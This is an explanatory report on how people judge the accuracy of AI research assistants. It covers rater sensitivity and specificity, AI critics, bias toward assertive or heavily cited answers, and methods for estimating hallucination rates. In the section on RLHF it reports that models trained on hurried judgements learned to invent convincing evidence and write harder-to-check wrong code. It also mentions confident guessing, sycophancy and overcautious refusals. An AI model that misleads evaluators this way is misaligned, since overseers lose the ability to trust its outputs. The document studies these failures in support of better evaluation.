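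FutureHouse checked official answers in Humanity's Last Exam using independent experts and Crow, an agent based on its PaperQA2 system. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the answers and supported about 50 per cent, while the remaining 20 per cent depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, later did its own check and reported an error rate of 18 per cent. FutureHouse may have flagged correct answers as wrong, or Scale AI's reviewers may have missed errors.

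The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The audit therefore shows that a quick approval is weak evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't prove that experts are unable to find these errors. The same concern applies to the OpenScholar study, whose raters spent only about five minutes comparing two long answers.

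The organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed, which probably made the problem worse. Ríos attributes the high error rate to this rule. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and the models answer 90 per cent of the other 950 correctly. Only 95 of those 950 pass the filter. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions also pass, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. About a third of the final test (50 out of 145) would then have wrong official answers, compared with 5 per cent of the submitted questions. Evaluators who collect "hard" questions for research assistants run the same risk and should check the reference answers again after filtering.

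### Errors found and false alarms

A rater's sensitivity is the share of real errors they detect, and their specificity is the share of correct items they leave unflagged. Making raters more suspicious can raise their sensitivity while lowering their specificity.

Suppose a research report contains 50 claims, two of them false. An aid that flags both false claims and a tenth of the true ones has perfect sensitivity, but about five of its seven warnings are false alarms. The aid still helps a rater who investigates each warning, because they have about seven claims to check instead of 50, but a rater who accepts every warning will report about seven errors when there are only two.

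For most aids, the evidence shows how many extra errors raters find but not how many correct statements they wrongly reject.

### Checklists and more time

The NASA checklist helped between five and eight more scientists notice invented citation details, but its effect on false alarms is unknown. Some of its questions could cause false alarms. For example, when asked whether the system had ignored any major points, a scientist trying to be thorough might name an omission they would not otherwise have considered important.

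The checklist was also tiring. Martin-Boyle and colleagues write that it had 34 questions, though their published version has 31. Applying all 31 to each of the twelve answers would mean 372 checks, with less than 20 seconds for each even if the checks filled the whole two-hour session.

The researchers suggest that software could look up citations in digital libraries and check whether the pages and tables an answer mentions exist. People would then have more time to judge whether the answer misses the main point, describes a technical principle wrongly or is based on a misreading of the question.

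An evaluator could also adapt the checklist to the type of question. Across the study's 188 questions, hallucinations made up 15 per cent of errors on questions about the validity of research and 14 per cent on those that asked the system to confirm a fact. Omissions made up 44 per cent of errors on questions about how a study was carried out. Some of these categories contained few questions, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a shorter checklist should include.

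No checklist will cover every error. The ten scientists noticed three kinds of hallucination that were not on theirs, including invented equations and false technical properties. It makes sense to let raters read freely before they use the checklist, so that they do not look only for the listed faults.

Giving raters more time helps less than one might hope. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers reviewed short pieces of code written by ChatGPT, in which other programmers had planted bugs. The reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals, but they found far fewer of the planted bugs than an AI critic did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the reviewers making few comments, then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

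The reviewers also raised far fewer false alarms than the AI critic. Both this study and GPQA show that long reviews can still miss a great deal. Neither gave some people more time than others, so they don't show how many errors an extra ten minutes would reveal. For research assistants, extra time is probably most useful when raters have to spend it on a specific task, such as opening the sources for the main claims.

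### Source excerpts beside each claim

Many research assistants show an excerpt from the source next to a claim, so raters don't have to find the right passage themselves. Bulian and colleagues tested a version of this by having raters check the key statements in GPT-4's climate answers against Wikipedia paragraphs.

The raters found full support in 12 per cent of 1,033 judgements, partial support in 55 per cent and no support in 33 per cent. They reported a contradiction in only four cases. The excerpts therefore seldom revealed an error directly, and usually did not settle the matter.

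Treating a lack of support as an error would have caused many false alarms. In 54 per cent of the answers, the excerpts supported none of the key statements, but the raters' average accuracy score was well above the middle of the scale. One such answer, which explained why climate scientists cannot ignore climate sensitivity (the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide), scored an average of 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy.

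GPT-4 wrote its answer first and then searched an encyclopedia for these excerpts. A research assistant that writes from retrieved papers should have excerpts that match its claims more closely, so a missing match would be a more serious warning. An excerpt can still mislead if the assistant leaves out a condition that appears two sentences later in the paper. Bulian and colleagues did not compare raters with and without excerpts on the same answers, so their experiment does not show whether excerpts alone help people find more errors. Testing that would require some claims with a matching excerpt, some with a subtly wrong one and some with an accurate excerpt that omits an important condition.

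### AI critics

An AI critic is a language model that points out possible errors in an answer and leaves the verdict to a person. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 questions and answers, each with one fault of a kind listed on their rating form. Three raters judged each answer without help, and three judged it with critiques from GPT-4.

| Raters who identified the fault | Without critiques | With critiques |
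|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 83% (25 of 30) | 93% (28 of 30) |
| At least two of three | 60% (18 of 30) | 77% (23 of 30) |
| All three | 33% (10 of 30) | 43% (13 of 30) |

Adding up each column gives 53 correct identifications out of a possible 90 without critiques and 64 with them, so the average rater found 59 per cent of the faults unaided and 71 per cent with critiques.

The table also suggests that raters tend to miss the same faults. If each of three raters had an independent 59 per cent chance of finding any fault, at least one would find it 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.41³). Without critiques, the actual figure was 83 per cent. Some faults are hard for everyone, so adding raters helps less than it would if they missed faults independently.

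Critiques raised the share of faults that at least two raters found by 17 points, but a simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 23 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The faults came from the whole form, which includes style and language, so 59 per cent is not a detection rate for false scientific claims. The scoring was also strict. In one case, every rater gave a low score for accuracy but ticked "incorrect" instead of the planted fault, reliance on anecdotal evidence.

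All 30 answers contained a fault, so the experiment could not measure false alarms on sound answers. An example from Bulian and colleagues' rating interface shows how false alarms might arise. GPT-4's critique of an answer about how much cows contribute to climate change was that it did not mention ways to reduce emissions, though nobody had asked about them.

Raters did not accept every critique, and they gave answers higher scores when they found the critique unhelpful. Bulian and colleagues interpret this as a sign of independent thought. It could also mean that GPT-4 wrote its least convincing critiques about the best answers, where there was little to criticise. Raters are probably most likely to defer to an objection when they cannot check it themselves. In the Allen Institute's comparison of expert and AI judgements, near experts often gave up their own view after reading the AI judge's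 reasons.

### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI studied the problem in more detail, though mainly with computer code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques. Programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. Other reviewers could then judge whether a critique had found the known bug, and separately whether it contained invented problems or trivial complaints.

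CriticGPT found more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented more problems. Reviewers who edited its critiques found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems than it did, though more than reviewers working without it. The researchers could adjust the length of CriticGPT's critiques. Longer ones included more real bugs but also more false claims, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a model.

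OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure matches the 60.4 per cent of comparisons in which reviewers preferred an assisted critique to an unassisted one, counting each tie as half. Equal critiques would have scored 50 per cent, so the preference is modest, and it does not mean that assisted reviewers found 60 per cent more bugs.

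An experiment with ordinary ChatGPT answers is closer to judging research assistants, because most of the tasks did not involve code. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it identified a problem, they asked people to review the answer with the critique. The reviewers confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of these cases. Without critiques, a second person gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time.

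CriticGPT chose which answers reviewers saw as well as critiquing them, so the difference between 24 and 6 per cent does not measure how much the critique helped each reviewer. Unaided reviewers might also have found more errors in those answers. In the other 76 per cent of cases, reviewers did not substantially lower the rating after the warning, which may have been false, trivial or wrongly rejected. CriticGPT was therefore useful for deciding which answers to check again, but most of its warnings did not justify failing an answer.

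In another test, reviewers had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. The researchers knew the right answer, and CriticGPT's critiques made no significant difference to the reviewers' accuracy. CriticGPT could not find the bugs in these solutions, which the researchers had chosen from many attempts because they were hard to tell apart. An aid that helps reviewers write fuller criticism may still not improve their verdicts on the hardest answers.

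Language models can also look for errors in scientific papers. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an experiment by Liu and Shah, who planted one technical error in each of 13 computer science papers. The models found seven of the errors, or 54 per cent, with a margin of error of about 27 points because there were so few papers.

All these critics date from 2023 and 2024. Current models should find more errors, though it is less clear whether they raise fewer false alarms. In FutureHouse's more recent audit, a literature agent worked with experts. Its result differed from Scale AI's, which shows that people can still disagree about which flagged answers are wrong.

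### How to test an aid

A convincing test would mix answers containing planted errors with answers that several people had carefully checked and found sound. The evaluator would randomly assign raters to work with or without the aid, and report sensitivity and specificity for both groups. The errors should include fabricated citations, real citations that do not support their claims, and false statements without a citation, because an aid may help with only one of these.

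The test would have to be much larger than 30 answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

judgements of faulty items. For the rise from 59 to 71 per cent in Bulian and colleagues' experiment, that comes to about 245 independent judgements per group, and more if several raters judge the same errors. The sound answers would come on top of that.

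Planted errors also differ from natural ones. The bugs that programmers inserted for McAleese and colleagues were more severe than those reviewers had previously caught in ChatGPT's code, but harder to find. An evaluator can reduce this problem by collecting real errors from earlier versions of the assistant, though this will miss any that nobody has noticed yet.

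## Do raters prefer clear answers that are wrong?

Raters who miss an error don't mark the answer down for it, so they have to choose between two answers mostly by what they can see, such as how well each is written.

A reader can tell within a minute whether an answer is fluent and well organized, but checking its accuracy takes far longer. An Asta report can have more than 70 in-text citations, and at three minutes each, checking them all would take over three and a half hours. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, argue that raters look for shortcuts, so they tend to judge texts by surface qualities like fluency instead of facts that take effort to check.

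Judging accuracy by clarity is often reasonable with human authors, since someone who explains coherent scattering clearly has usually understood it. But language models write fluently whether or not a statement is true, so their fluency doesn't help readers spot errors. In one of Hosking and colleagues' experiments, raters found language mistakes in fewer than 1 per cent of texts. In another, the researchers found factual errors in about 20 per cent of the texts that models wrote without special instructions.

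### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking and colleagues hired online workers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The texts came from 2023 language models, including Cohere's Command and the open models Falcon 40B and MPT 30B.

In the first experiment, one group of workers marked errors of ten kinds in 900 texts, and another group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it much less. This could mean that people care little about facts, or that the scorers missed many of the factual errors.

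The second experiment tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. The models had hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Workers marked the errors they saw, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

| Tone | Texts in which workers marked a factual error | Texts in which researchers marked one |
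|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the texts became more assertive, workers marked fewer errors, while the researchers found more. Workers marked more than half as many errors as the researchers in cautious texts, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

The researchers' column is weaker evidence than the workers'. The researchers checked about 300 texts, or roughly 50 to 60 for each tone, so the 12-point difference between cautious and assertive texts has a margin of error of about 15 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that assertive texts contain more errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The workers judged several times as many texts, and the drop in their column from 7.1 to 2.2 per cent is less likely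 to be due to chance.

The workers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they worked quickly. They earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, at a median rate of over 13 pounds an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

Workers gave higher overall quality scores to texts that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) and to texts with more complex language (0.53). They seem to have liked texts that sounded expert, though a text's quality may also have made it seem more assertive. Making the language simpler or more complex hardly changed how many factual errors they marked.

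### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) changed the explanation accompanying a model's answer while keeping the answer the same. The 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

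The main experiment on length compared long explanations, short explanations and no explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Responses without an explanation gave only the answer and the model's confidence level, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long explanations.

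The longer explanations did not help participants recognise wrong answers. The researchers measured this with the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models' explanations did not convey all the information the models had about whether their answers were right. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, while participants who read the ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. Participants were much less confident when an explanation said "I am not sure" than when it said "I am sure". They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the cases the researchers selected because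 the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply the right one.

These participants had little knowledge of their own to judge the answers by. When they rejected a model's multiple-choice answer and chose another, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. Scientists reading about their own specialty can check a long explanation against what they know, but outside it they may be in much the same position as the participants.

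### Citations that win votes

Readers can count citations without opening any of them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied votes from a public site where people compared answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search. Between March and May 2025, users cast more than 12,000 votes on 13 models. The researchers added features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A leads answer B by *z* on a feature, and *β* is the weight of that feature, the formula becomes

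P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *βz*))

The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, so an answer that led by one unit on the researchers' normalized scale would have a 55 per cent chance of beating one from an equally strong model. Length had a weight of 0.334, and the same lead would give a 58 per cent chance.

The researchers then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations against the web pages they cited. Citations that supported their claims had a weight of 0.29, almost the same as the 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject, and others were attached to claims that differed subtly from the page. A voter would have had to open the page to notice either problem.

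Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many citations may also be more thorough, and voters may have chosen it for that reason. To test for causation, researchers could add irrelevant citations to an answer, change nothing else, and check whether it wins more votes.

### Are scientists harder to impress?

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar analysis of researchers' votes on SciArena.

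| Feature of the answer | Weight in Search Arena | Weight in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Included above |

The number of citations had almost no effect on SciArena's voters, and length had less than half the effect it had in Search Arena. Citations that failed to support their claims counted against an answer. This is the best evidence here that people with research experience pay attention to whether a citation supports its claim.

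But the two sites differ in their answers as well as their voters. SciArena removes formatting and gives both models the same 30 passages, so its competing answers probably differ less in length and sources than those on the other site. Zhao and colleagues also put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, whose combined weight would be negative even if voters penalized only the contradicting ones. In both studies a language model classified the citations, and some of its labels were probably wrong.

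The votes also don't show that researchers checked the facts. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving o3, then the top-ranked model, and named four strengths of its answers: detail about the cited papers, precise terminology, clear structure and broad coverage. A voter can see most of these without opening a paper. But they also looked at a sample of poor or losing answers and found that conflict with the cited papers was one of five common faults, so accuracy did have some influence.

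Other studies of experts have had mixed results. Shortening OpenScholar's answers hardly changed how often raters preferred them, but the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study may have mistaken length and polish for correctness when they rated whole answers instead of single sentences. The rating format may have affected their judgments as much as their medical knowledge did.

More votes would not remove a preference for style if voters hold it consistently. When SciArena's initial voters judged the same answers again after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 82 per cent of the time. This suggests that experts disagree more because of lasting differences in what they want than because of momentary lapses.

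None of these experiments had raters choose between a clear answer known to be wrong and a clumsy one known to be right. An evaluator could test this by taking a verified answer to a research question, planting one error in a copy, and having an editor write a clear and a clumsy version of each. The share of raters who chose the clear wrong answer over the clumsy right one would measure the preference directly.

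### When ratings train the model

A bias that shifts the result of one comparison by a few percentage points can have a much larger effect in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Qualities that raters reward therefore become more common, whether accuracy or an authoritative tone. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2, which Meta had trained in this way, was more assertive than other models whose texts had the same quality scores. The models also differed in other ways, so the researchers call this preliminary evidence.

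Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks that have known answers. In the reading task, Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder wrote code to solve a problem. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

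The researchers trained the reading model separately on two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They had noticed that people who checked programs relied on a few simple tests of their own.

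Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers accepted | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
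|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People accepted more answers after training, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. With the first reward, people judging the reading answers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of easy and difficult questions cannot explain the result.

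The model trained on the reading task gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented evidence that people found more convincing. One reader cited an argument's made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing with it. In the programming task, training made incorrect code harder to read and its errors harder to find, so people relied more on their own tests, which the code often passed.

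Wen and colleagues tested several other explanations. Between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes once the model had been trained, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. People also tried at least as hard, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the result, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

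The three-minute limit narrows what the reading task can show. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,700 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would finish only about a fifth of it in that time. The researchers did not test people with more time or different levels of expertise, and they asked raters only whether an answer was right or wrong. They also used much smaller models than those in current research assistants. Their experiment shows that training on hurried judgements can make errors harder to catch, but it does not show how often this happens in commercial products.

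Training on human feedback can also reduce false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can easily recognise many of these, so rewarding the answers they prefer also favours true ones. Feedback offers less protection against subtle errors in research answers, which are harder to recognise. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also reports that raters like to be agreed with, so an assistant trained on their ratings might favour the user's own hypothesis.

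### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace hallucination to two stages of training. A model first learns patterns from a large collection of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can only memorize them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, theory predicts the model will give false answers about at least a fifth of them. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage that. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

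Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, which is never lower than the zero for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the major tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The cautious model says "I don't know" to the other 30, while the guessing model guesses and gets 20 per cent of them right. The guessing model scores 76 and the cautious model scores 70, although the guessing model has made 24 false statements and the cautious model none. If each wrong answer cost a point, the guessing model would score 52 (76 − 24). In general, if a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays only when

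*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With a penalty of one point, a model should guess only if it is more than 50 per cent sure.

This remedy depends on the grader recognising wrong answers. Suppose a human rater applies the same penalty but notices only half of the 24 errors. The 12 unnoticed errors each earn a point and the other 12 each lose one, so the guessing model scores 76 again and beats the cautious model. If the rater notices a share *d* of the errors, the 30 guesses earn 6 + 24(1 − *d*) − 24*d* = 30 − 48*d* points. The cautious model wins only if the rater notices over 62.5 per cent of the errors, which is slightly above the 59 per cent of planted faults that Bulian and colleagues' raters found unaided.

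Doubling the penalty would lower the required share to about 42 per cent, but raters would also have to score "I don't know" above a confident mistake. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study instead lowered their overall scores far more for refusals than for factual errors. Developers of research assistants face similar pressure to provide an answer, which is partly why Ai2 let Scholar QA write from memory.

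### When the clearer answer should win

If two answers are equally accurate, the clearer one is better because a researcher will understand it sooner and is less likely to misread it. Extra length can also help if it adds a method or a conflicting result that the reader needs. A confident tone is right for a settled finding, and excessive caution can lead models to refuse reasonable requests. Hosking and colleagues' cautious instructions raised the share of such requests that the models refused from 3.5 to 24 per cent.

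Clear writing can also help people find mistakes. In one of Wen and colleagues' programming examples, the model's code before training was wrong, but it put a key step in a separate, clearly named function, where readers could easily find the error. After training, the code was still wrong, but it had no such function and was full of nested conditions. Similarly, errors are easier to find in a research answer that gives each claim its own sentence and source than in one that attaches six citations to a long paragraph.

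## What can ratings establish about how often a system hallucinates?

Clear writing makes errors easier to find, but a developer or a buyer also wants to know how many errors there are, including those nobody found. After raters read 100 answers, a developer can report an average accuracy score, the number of errors the raters found, or an estimate of how often the assistant makes errors. Raters can give a score based only on their opinions, but they must mark specific errors to produce a count. An estimate of the true rate must also account for errors the raters missed and correct statements they marked as wrong.

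An accuracy score cannot be converted into a hallucination rate. An average of 4.5 out of 5 could mean that half the answers got a 5 and half got a 4, perhaps for small slips, or that seven answers in eight got a 5 and the eighth got a 1. The score also depends on who the raters are, as the two groups who judged GPT-4's climate answers showed.

People who count errors instead of rating accuracy can also miss many of them. In the assertive texts that Hosking and colleagues studied, online workers marked factual errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did, and the researchers may have missed some too.

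### What counts as an error, and out of how many?

Evaluators have to define an error before they can count errors. A true sentence that cites the wrong paper is an error if they check citations, but not if they check only facts.

Partly supported claims make hallucination harder to define. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes a scheme that scores each pair of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. A report with ten partly supported claims would average 0, and so would a report with five fully supported claims and five unsupported ones. The scheme also includes the share of pairs with full support, which would be zero for the first report and 50 per cent for the second.

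According to *DEER* (2025), existing citation checkers typically examine only sentences with a citation, so they can miss errors in uncited claims. Suppose an answer contains 20 cited claims, two of them wrong, and 20 uncited claims, six of them wrong. Such a checker would report an error rate of 10 per cent, but the rate for the whole answer is 20 per cent. *DEER* partly solves this by tracing an uncited sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on and testing it against their sources.

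The evaluator also has to choose a unit, which can be a claim, a citation or a whole answer. Suppose 2 per cent of an assistant's claims are wrong and each answer contains 40 claims. If errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.55

The same assistant therefore has an error rate of 2 per cent per claim and 55 per cent per answer. If each answer contained 100 claims, the rate per answer would be 87 per cent.

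Real errors probably cluster, because misreading one paper can make several sentences wrong. If claims came in groups of four that were either all correct or all wrong, only 18 per cent of the 40-claim answers would contain an error (1 − 0.98¹⁰), but each of those would contain at least four errors.

Finally, an evaluator has to sample at random, first from the questions that users ask and then from the claims in the answers. Hwang and colleagues had raters check the claims most central to a report. That is a good way to look for harmful errors, but the resulting rate applies only to central claims. A sample of answers that users had complained about would exaggerate the rate.

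### What a clean record shows

Suppose raters read 100 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If a share *p* of all answers contained an error and raters always noticed it, the probability of finding none in *n* answers would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the true error rate of about 3/*n*, or about 3 per cent for 100 answers.

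If raters notice only 30 per cent of faulty answers, the upper limit on the error rate rises to 3/(0.3 × *n*), or about 10 per cent for 100 answers. An assistant that made errors in a tenth of its answers would have about a 5 per cent chance that raters noticed none of them. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the same raters would have to read 1,000 answers without finding an error. At five minutes an answer, that would take 83 hours.

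When raters report no errors, their ratings also provide no information about errors they had no means of finding. If none of them opened a source, they would have caught almost no unsupported claims, and their ratings could not give a useful upper limit on the hallucination rate, however many answers they rated.

### Correcting for imperfect raters

Usually raters find some errors, but they miss others and raise false alarms. The share of claims they flag is

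observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers real errors that raters catch, and the second covers correct claims that they wrongly flag. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose raters flag 8 per cent of claims, with a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. The estimated true error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1), or 5.5 per cent. Out of every 100 claims, raters flag about three real errors and five correct claims, and they miss about two errors. The observed rate is too high because the wrongly flagged claims outnumber the missed errors.

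The result depends heavily on specificity when errors are rare, as the same example shows:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 11.9% |
| 97% | 8.8% |
| 95% | 5.5% |
| 92% | 0% |

In every row, raters flag 8 per cent of claims and catch 60 per cent of the errors. Raters with a specificity of 92 per cent would flag that many claims even if the assistant never made a mistake. With a specificity of 90 per cent, the formula gives a negative error rate, which would mean the assumed specificity was too low or the sample was unusual.

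An evaluator can use planted errors to measure how often raters catch errors, and verified correct claims to measure how often raters wrongly flag them, as in a test of an aid for raters. The planted errors should be of the same kinds as those in the main study. The detection rate from Bulian and colleagues' experiment, for example, includes faults of style, so it would be a poor estimate of how often raters catch false scientific claims.

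### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two independent raters can give some idea of how many errors both missed. Suppose rater A finds 12 errors in a set of answers, rater B finds 10, and six of these are the same. Rater B found half of A's 12 errors. If B also found half of all the errors, there must be 20, because B found 10. In general,

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found)/errors both found

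The two raters found 16 different errors between them (12 + 10 − 6), so an estimated four remain that neither found. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The calculation assumes that A is equally likely to find an error whether or not B found it. That is seldom true of research answers. Both raters may notice a wrong publication year for a famous paper but miss that a cited paper studied rats instead of people.

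Suppose there are 30 errors, and each of two raters has a 90 per cent chance of finding any of the 10 easy ones but only a 10 per cent chance of finding any of the 20 hard ones. On average, each rater would find 11 errors, and they would have about 8.3 in common. The formula would give a total of 14.6. Together the raters would have found nearly 14 different errors, so the evaluator would conclude that only about one was missing, when about 16 were.

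Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, and it may be most misleading when two raters agree closely. False alarms raise the estimate. If two of the errors that only A reported were not errors, the estimated total in the first example would fall from 20 to about 17. The evaluator should verify each reported error before using the formula, and treat the result as a minimum if both raters worked the same way. It would help to pair raters who use different methods, such as a subject expert who checks whether the claims make sense and a librarian who opens every source.

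### Sentences and their citations

Some researchers have avoided the problem of overall scores by having people check one statement at a time. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four web search engines that wrote cited answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). They gave each one 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, Reddit questions and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam.

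The study's 34 annotators first removed sentences that made no claim about the outside world, such as a chatbot's remarks about itself. All remaining sentences needed a source, even if they seemed obvious. Annotators measured citation recall by judging whether the cited pages fully supported each sentence, and citation precision by judging whether each citation gave full, partial or no support.

A partly supporting citation counted towards precision only if the citations together supported the whole sentence and none did so alone. For example, a sentence might state that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count.

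On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported their sentence. According to one example answer, the James Webb Space Telescope took the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The cited page reported only that researchers had used the telescope for the first time to confirm such a planet.

A true sentence with no citation would also fail the test, so the other 48.5 per cent of sentences were not all false. Liu and colleagues measured how far a reader could verify the answers, not how often the answers were wrong.

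The annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision. Systems whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The study covered only four systems, so the figure may not hold more widely. Liu and colleagues suspected that some systems copied text closely from web pages, which kept the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant material. Still, someone choosing among the four by perceived usefulness alone would probably have picked one with poor citations.

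### Experts check the facts themselves

A citation check cannot detect a false statement that matches its source. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy more directly in *Kosmos*. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and searching the literature, then writes reports that cite code or a paper for every statement.

The researchers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists checked each statement by repeating the relevant analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers behind it, and marked it as supported or refuted. The paper gives percentages, and the counts in the table are the ones that fit them.

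| Basis of the statement | Statements experts supported | Share | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 9 points |
| Scientific literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 14 points |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 22 points |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 8 points |

The literature statements are the closest to what an AI research assistant writes. Experts refuted eight of the 19 interpretations, which combined literature and data. With so few interpretations, the true share of accurate ones could be anywhere from about 36 to 80 per cent. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators noticed that it often made claims that were too strong.

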